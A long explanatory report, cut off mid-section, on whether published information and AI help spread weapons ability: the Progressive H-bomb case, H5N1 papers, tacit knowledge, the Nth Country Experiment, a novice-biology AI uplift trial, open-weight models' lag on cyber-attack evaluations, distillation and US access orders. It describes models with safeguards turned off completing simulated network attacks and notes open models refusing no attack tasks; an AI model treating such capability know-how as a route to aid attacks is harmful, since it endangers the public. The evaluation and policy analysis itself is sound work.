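In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. Judge Robert Warren found that some of the article's concepts were not yet public. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists and technicians, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner by sparing it some "blind alleys". He weighed the risk that wrongly allowing the article might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation" against the serious infringement of press freedom if he wrongly stopped it.

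The injunction lasted about six months. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had described his own hydrogen bomb design in a letter to a senator. The government got an order against one newspaper that had the letter, but another, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government then abandoned its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine published Morland's article in November. According to Parker (*United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, 2009), judges still use Warren's opinion as a guide in disputes over classified information.

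The lawsuit may have helped foreign weapons designers. Readers could not have known from the article alone whether Morland was right, but when the government went to court, it in effect confirmed that he mostly was. A group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained about this to another senator.

The other dispute concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but kills many of those it does. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board changed its mind. *Nature* published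 Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both without redactions.

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his manuscript to *Science*. It saw this as the only instrument it had, according to slides archived by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA, 2021). Fouchier argued that export rules did not cover his paper and asked for the licence under protest. The government granted it in April 2012, and the paper was to appear after some amendments (DutchNews, *Controversial bird flu virus will be published in Science after all*, 2012).

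In September 2013 a Dutch court upheld the licence requirement. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted that similar studies in the Netherlands would then also need a permit. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015, but only on procedural grounds. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) asked whether this put the debate back where it started.

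Even if the Netherlands had refused the licence, readers would still have had Kawaoka's paper, which the Dutch rules did not cover.

### What the bomb programmes could not copy

When Warren ruled in 1979, five countries had hydrogen bombs. Since then only India and North Korea have claimed to have tested one, and many outside experts doubt India's claim. Nobody is known to have made a weapon from the H5N1 papers.

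This record doesn't prove that the information was hard to use, because few people want such weapons and a state that had one might hide it. The histories of programmes that did try to build weapons are better evidence.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied the history of the atomic bomb. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, equations or diagrams, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from each other. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach a child to do it. If building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, a country can have every document and still be unable to build one.

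The physicists who began the American wartime project expected the atomic bomb to be easy to design. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple, MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

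The fuller version of the argument, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers said that even the best computer models only approximate a real explosion. They filled the gaps with judgement they had developed by working with experienced colleagues and watching tests.

This judgement takes a long time to learn. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, only about 50 people in the United States had reached that level.

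Countries that stole or were given designs still had to learn most of this for themselves. The Soviet Union tried to copy the American bomb using documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied on the American project. It took four years, slightly longer than the original project. US officials said that China later gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistan needed several years to master one part of it.

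From the mid-1970s, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme searched the open literature thoroughly, acquired relevant computer programs, and bought specialised equipment from companies in at least seven countries, but in 1991 it still had no bomb. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled the reactor that Iraq probably meant to use, which forced it onto a harder route. But MacKenzie and Spinardi think the more general problem was a shortage of skilled people.

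None of these cases shows the effect of tacit knowledge alone. Most countries had to produce their plutonium or enriched uranium while they were designing the bomb, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Designers who stressed the limits of computer models may also have been defending nuclear tests, which many of them did not want to give up. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both problems, but reply to the second that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered.

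Dennis concludes, more modestly, that a country without the tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but will not necessarily have to give up. This fits the evidence better, since every country in these examples except Iraq eventually got a bomb.

Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Of the four countries known by the mid-1990s to have taken that step after the United States, three did it faster than the Americans had. Morland's article was about this step, so Warren had more reason to worry about it than about an article on a first atomic bomb. But only a country that already had atomic bombs, or nearly had them, could have used the information.

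### Why biology has not been much easier

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) found in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that biological weapons programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent. This was true even though they did not need a reactor or an enrichment plant, which might have made published research more useful to them.

Written protocols leave out much of what makes an experiment work. Scientists adapt the protocols they use and rarely record the changes, so another laboratory usually learns a method from a visiting researcher who can demonstrate it. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) single out this point in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. This problem affects anyone who has only the published paper, including honest scientists trying to repeat the result.

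The way a programme is run can make the problem worse. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages and political interference led staff to focus on following the approved procedure, and some faked their results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and generally low priority.

Secrecy adds to these difficulties because it keeps people from sharing what they have learned. In an earlier article in *International Security*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in South Africa's small programme and in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, after its attempts at biological weapons had failed. A terrorist group can't safely phone the scientists who wrote a paper to ask why an experiment isn't working, as a university laboratory can.

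These obstacles slowed the Soviet programme but did not stop it. According to a defector, it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite its inefficiencies. The Soviet state could pay for years of trial and error by a large staff, so its success is weak evidence of what a small group could do.

The skill a task requires also falls over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, and now laboratories buy a machine. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that communications technology has also partly lowered the barrier. Eden asked in 2016 whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusions would hold for new gene-editing tools, and thought this would depend on which steps still required practice.

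### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn whether a small country could design an atomic bomb without access to secret information. The name referred to the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined the following year, and Pipkorn later left. None of the three had designed a weapon before.

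The physicists could use only unclassified sources. They had to put every question to the supervising committee in writing, because the laboratory worried that a facial expression might reveal something. They finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work.

Dobson and Selden learned whether the design would have worked only after their last briefing. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, then told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as large as the Hiroshima explosion, according to documents and interviews collected by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington.

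This is good evidence that the United States could not keep a bomb design secret. The three physicists had even chosen a harder type of bomb than they needed to, partly because they found the problem more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers pointed out that a real government would probably care more about quick results. The physicists also knew from the start, unlike the Los Alamos scientists, that a bomb was possible.

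But the experiment tested only the design. Nobody made the plutonium, shaped the parts or assembled the device. The report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million in 1960s money, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have produced the design, and said the three who did were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had Livermore's computers and its unclassified library.

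Nobody exploded the bomb, so the verdict that it would have worked also rests on the judgement of experts. Livermore's early history is a reason for some caution. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its staff had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two test devices still fizzled, and one failed to knock down the tower it stood on. Livermore's designers had deliberately tried something new, which made failure more likely, whereas Dobson and Selden could stay closer to what others had shown to be possible. Their design may well have worked, but a country building it would probably have had to fix problems that did not appear on paper.

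The experiment is mostly consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, because they conceded that a crude bomb might need less tacit knowledge than the sophisticated weapons their interviewees had mostly worked on. But the most reliable obstacle to building nuclear weapons has been getting the plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

Unlike a paper, a language model can answer questions. Someone whose experiment has failed can describe what happened, or upload a photograph, and ask what to try next. This could replace some of the help a beginner would otherwise need from an experienced colleague.

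In January 2024, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was sceptical of new tools, including AI, saying they create problems of their own that require new kinds of expertise to solve, according to George Mason University's summary of her podcast interview (2024). The interview took place before the release of models that scored better than experts on biology tests.

High scores on those tests don't show that a beginner can do the laboratory work with a model's help. Most public studies have asked people to find information or write a plan, and most of the laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

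The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use the internet without AI. Between June and August 2025, each participant could spend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can get similarly unfiltered help.

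The participants had five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small amounts of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that researchers use in gene therapy, and measure RNA. Staff gave them the goals and safety training, but no protocols or technical advice.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was well within what chance would produce, and there was no statistically significant difference on the individual tasks either.

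This null result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the low rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded on 21 of those steps.

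Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so this estimate should carry less weight than the result they had planned to report. But the range makes it unlikely that these models tripled a beginner's chances.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA. Participants needed them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular fragments and chemicals, and the models often gave wrong answers. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Choosing the right materials takes no manual skill, so the models' mistakes here concerned knowledge that somebody could have written down. A model that made fewer of these mistakes could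 help beginners more, even if it taught them nothing about handling cells.

The internet group's results are also some evidence against the theory of tacit knowledge. Biologists traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep cells alive, and experts had expected beginners to find it hard. More than half of those without AI managed it without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show a movement that is hard to describe in a written protocol, so some knowledge that used to pass only from person to person is now public.

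### Why newer models may do better

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, for several reasons. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. They mention that models specialised in biology already make fewer errors with sequences and protocols. People are also getting more practice at using AI. The participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although that is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Software that guides the user through each step, or machines that carry out the steps automatically, could help more than a chat window.

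However, people in the AI group who relied more heavily on the models were not significantly more likely to succeed in the cell task. Their confidence that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. If beginners can't recognise a wrong answer, asking more questions may not help. A more accurate model would reduce this problem even if beginners got no better at spotting errors.

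The trial also left out much of what a weapons programme involves. Participants had a laboratory and materials ready for them, and did not have to link the tasks into one project. A real group might have trouble buying what it needed, especially if DNA suppliers screened its orders. But it could also work for longer than eight weeks and recruit someone with laboratory experience. Help that makes little difference to a beginner may be more useful to a trained biologist, who can ask better questions and spot bad answers.

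### Instructions for a computer and instructions for a person

People without the skill of the NSA programmers who wrote EternalBlue could still use it, because a computer carries out every instruction exactly as written. A scientific paper contains instructions for a person, who has to interpret them, notice when something looks wrong and know what to change. That is why Hortmann could rebuild PGP from a printed book, while Pakistan needed years to copy a bomb from a design that had already worked. The book contained the complete program, and any typing mistake would show up when Hortmann tried to run it.

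The difference gets smaller as people build laboratory skills into machines, as they did with PCR. A language model also puts some of the skill into a file, but only the part that people have written down, drawn or filmed. It can explain a step that a paper leaves out if somebody has described that step elsewhere, though developers can try to prevent this by keeping some biological data out of its training. It can't do the laboratory work by hand, obtain plutonium or manage a team that has to work in secret.

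Better models can also make old publications more useful. The H5N1 papers have been public since 2012. Few readers could probably have repeated the work then with the help available to them, but the papers will still be public when a beginner can get much better advice. If that advice comes from an open-weight model, no government will be able to recall the model or the papers.

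## How soon do the abilities of the best AI models appear in models anyone can download?

The best AI models at any given time have usually been hosted ones. Other companies then publish open-weight models that can do much the same things, usually some months later. Governments and companies can use this delay, called the capability lag, to estimate how long an ability will be available only behind a developer's filters and account checks. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 lie between three and ten months, depending on what researchers test and how they measure the lag.

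### How researchers calculate the lag

Researchers give open and closed models the same tests. For an open model released on date *t* with score *s*, they look for the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the release dates:

lag = *t* − min{*t*ⱼ : *s*ⱼ ≥ *s*}

Here *t*ⱼ and *s*ⱼ are the release date and score of closed model *j*.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot AI published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the open model lagged by about five months. This lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so Epoch AI calculates it for each day of a period and takes the average.

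The scores are estimates, and Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this lenient rule, the average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher best estimate, as in the Kimi K2.6 example, the average was six months.

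In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months. The rise to four months is weak evidence that they are falling further behind, because the earlier figure covers almost three years and the later one only five months. The gap in index points hardly changed, rising from about 7 to 8.

Epoch AI also compared countries and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open models, but in 2023 and 2024 several of the leading ones came from Meta, an American company. That probably explains part of the difference between the lag for Chinese models and the lag for open models.

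All these figures measure how long open models took to match earlier closed models. A four-month lag in May 2026 means that open models had by then caught up with closed models from about January. Nobody could yet know how long open models would take to match the closed models of May.

### Tests of hacking ability

On cyber tasks, the lag seems to be somewhat longer than on Epoch AI's general index. GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that built the Firefox exploits, had the highest score of any open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026. The best closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag, about seven months, on a test of reasoning from photographs about IKEA furniture assembly.

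The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading models that anyone can download four to seven months behind the best models in these abilities. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

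AISI's result comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years of it, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model from five months earlier.

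The second kind is a simulated company network with about twenty machines, which AISI calls The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and not at the frontier of hacking ability.

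The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about seventy times. Repeated attempts help only with steps that the model can sometimes complete.

AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not tune its software to maximise their performance. It also warns against applying the result to abilities other than hacking.

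### Kimi K3 and its successor

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot AI published its weights. One test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

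An intruder ideally wants to run their own code on the victim's computer. According to CAISI (2026), K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models achieved it for 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times.

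K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack.

The difference between 32% and 76% is large, but calculating the lag in time would require knowing when a closed model first scored 32%. AISI had seen some of the largest jumps in its testing history in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Just after such a jump, a model only a few months behind can have less than half the leader's score.

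The testers had also turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The public versions have them on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Someone who wants help with an attack may therefore get more from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. If the two models are equally capable, the hosted release came about four months after Anthropic's model and the weights about five. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, while the hacking ability of models anyone can download had risen.

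*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one of the new networks in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 only came close. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

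Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The model refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. But these networks had no human defenders, and neither model got through the hardest one. Two newer OpenAI models had already got through it, so closed models were still ahead in December. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach that level in 2027.

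### Why the estimates differ

Anyone can see the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train a model on similar ones, or accidentally on the same ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to trail closed models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. Its general index relies on public results, so four months is probably too low an estimate of the lag.

The measured lag can depend heavily on the choice of test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios. But on Epoch AI's cyber index, it was six to seven months behind.

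Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. They found that both could build complete exploits without human help, and noted that Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, five months before they wrote. They compared only this ability, and the two models may not be equally good at it. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the US government's testers separately found that GLM-5.3 had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model.

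A benchmark from 2023 may also be too easy to separate the models of 2026, and a new one may be so hard that every older model scores near zero. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this makes it a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks.

Downloadable models tend to lag further behind the best models on long tasks than on short ones. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the separate tasks and almost seven behind on the simulated network. Part of this gap may arise because small differences in reliability at each step compound over a long attack. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *q*, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes all 32 steps with probability *q*³². Its chance of finishing is 72% if *q* is 99%, but 19% if *q* is 95%. Real models can retry a failed step, which weakens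 the effect. AISI also treats its network results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than separate tasks.

Finally, the calculation starts from the closed model's release, but the developer may have had the model earlier. If companies use their best models internally for two months before releasing them, a measured lag of four to seven months means that open models are six to nine months behind what those companies have. Epoch AI lists this as another reason its estimate may be too short. The longer figure is the one to use for how far ahead the leading companies are, and the measured lag is the one to use for how soon after release an ability becomes available outside the developer's control.

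An open model can also improve after its release, since anyone can train it further or write better software around it. A test on release day may therefore overstate the lag of the versions people use a few months later.

### How ability spreads without the file

Companies can mostly catch up without stealing model weights, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains, so a lag of a few months doesn't imply that someone keeps stealing them. The essay examines how companies with little computing power stay close to companies with about ten times as much. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

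Rivals can read what leading AI developers publish. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

Researchers also take what they know to new employers, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Others move to the leading companies, which usually pay more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

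Sometimes a company can reproduce an advance knowing only that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model that it had trained to reason at length before answering. It did not publish the method, but several other companies had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with perhaps a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess. The physicists in Livermore's bomb experiment also knew from the start that what they were trying to design was possible.

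These routes shorten the lag but don't remove it. Even a company that learned every detail of a rival's method on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need to know. The leading companies can also copy from MiniMax and Z.ai just as easily, particularly when those two publish their weights.

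Published weights give other developers a head start, because they can skip the most expensive stage of training. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training", according to its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the further training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. For GLM-5.3, it included practising cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 came out only two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai has more money and skill than most groups that could download GLM-5.2, but those groups could start from the same weights.

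### Distillation

Distillation passes ability from a strong model, the teacher, to another model, the student. The student's developer collects questions of the kind it wants the student to answer well, such as programming problems. The developer sends them to the teacher, often through the hosted service that ordinary customers use, and saves the answers. It then throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code to see if it works.

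Next, the developer trains the student to give the answers that are left. Let *x* be a question and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on the tokens of the teacher's answer. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. *L* falls as the student gets better at predicting what the teacher wrote. The student never receives the teacher's weights, and the two models can have quite different designs.

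Distillation in the strict sense uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the answer alone. Companies with closed models generally don't reveal all of these probabilities, so rivals have to train on the text the models produce. Some companies also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, partly to make imitation harder.

DeepSeek demonstrated the method openly in January 2025 by training smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba on answers from its own model, R1. Epoch AI's essay gives the smaller models' scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

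| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model reached most of the teacher's score on the easier mathematics but less than half of its score on AIME and GPQA. Someone who wants one narrow ability may therefore need only a small model, but copying the teacher's abilities broadly takes a larger one.

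Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million tokens for K3's answers, so that much text from K3 would cost $60,000.

### Who has distilled whom?

American developers and officials say that Chinese companies have distilled their models without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens from Claude. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US President's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using the best answers from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

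DeepSeek responded to the suspicion about R1 in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's answers in the underlying model's training data, but that some of the web pages in that data contained many such answers, so the model could have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims. A company can see from its logs that a group of accounts sent millions of similar questions, but not what the people behind them did with the answers.

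People disagree about how much distillation contributed, even if all the accusations are true. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did well on general tests and badly on hacking. If Moonshot AI trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge, K3 would have seen few examples of exploits. This is plausible, but K3 would have had the same weakness if Moonshot AI had simply not trained it on hacking. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 three months after K3's release. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and blocks dangerous requests, so collecting its answers to such requests should have been difficult. Moonshot AI probably achieved at least some of this improvement without Mythos's answers.

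Epoch AI's essay tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company reach nearly the same broad ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can account for at most this sixfold saving. The essay also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that reasoning models usually need a lot of trial-and-error learning, which a developer can't replace by copying answers.

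The disagreement matters because closed developers can make distillation harder. If distillation explains most of the catching up, they could lengthen the lag by limiting who uses their best models and closing suspicious accounts. If rivals mainly rely on published methods and their own experiments, such limits would achieve much less. They also wouldn't prevent distillation from open-weight models, which people can run without being monitored.

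### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper over time, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that a company with a large budget can use the same savings to train a better model than before. The companies that spend most on computing therefore tend to reach new abilities first, even as older abilities spread.

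A rough calculation shows how the two effects produce a lag. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much computing power as a follower, and for both of them the product of computing power and efficiency grows by a factor *G* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

ln *R* / ln *G*

years. If budgets and efficiency both triple every year, *G* is 9, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power is about a year behind. The lag stays the same as long as *R* and *G* do, however good both companies' models become.

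The measured lags are only four to seven months, which at the same growth rates corresponds to an *R* of about two to four. Distillation and copied methods could make up the difference, which would fit Epoch AI's guess that distillation gives a several-fold saving. But these growth rates are only illustrative, and training runs may differ by less than companies' total budgets do.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2.5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the general index, compared with GPT-5's 150.

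The lag could grow if *R* does. American companies are building much larger data centres, and Chinese companies have trouble getting chips. The leaders can also use their best models to speed up their research. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The lag for open models also depends on whether companies keep publishing their weights. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a hosted service, though it reportedly plans to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

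Whether the access effect or the performance effect matters more depends on the kind of danger. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause serious harm, people will eventually be able to download a model with that skill, even if the best companies' models stay far ahead. If an attacker has to beat a defender who also uses AI, the defender can benefit from a better model.

### When home computers catch up

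Few people can run a model like K3.1 Pro at home, but smaller models catch up too. Epoch AI puts the lag between the best models and those that run on a single gaming graphics card at six to twelve months. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, a model running on a home computer would match it between October 2026 and April 2027.

That is probably too early for long cyberattacks. The finding comes from general benchmarks, which tend to overstate what small models can do. The models distilled from R1 also fell furthest behind it on the hardest questions. A small model that matches Mythos Preview's average score could still fail early in a 32-step attack. It might do much better at a single task, such as finding one type of flaw in source code, if someone had trained it specifically for that.

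## Can a country keep an AI service in, or a foreign model out?

Until an open-weight model catches up, a new AI ability is available only through hosted models, and their developers can cut users off. In June 2026 the American government tried to use this control to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. It has also considered how to keep Americans from using Chinese open-weight models, which is much harder because anyone can download them.

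### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strict filters against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer filters, and only a few vetted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

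Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it did so because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

A user's internet address gives a rough idea of which country they are in, but the order depended on citizenship and residence status. Anthropic could lawfully serve a Canadian engineer in Boston who had permanent residence, but not a Canadian colleague working there on a visa. The company's own foreign employees lost access too. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that many people also use hosted models through cloud platforms or other firms' products. In those cases the developer may not know who typed a question.

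Anthropic could have asked every user for a passport, but even a very good check makes many mistakes with this many users. If 100 million foreigners tried to use a model and the check caught 99.9% of them, 100,000 would still get in, and the company might face a penalty for each.

### The government's reasons

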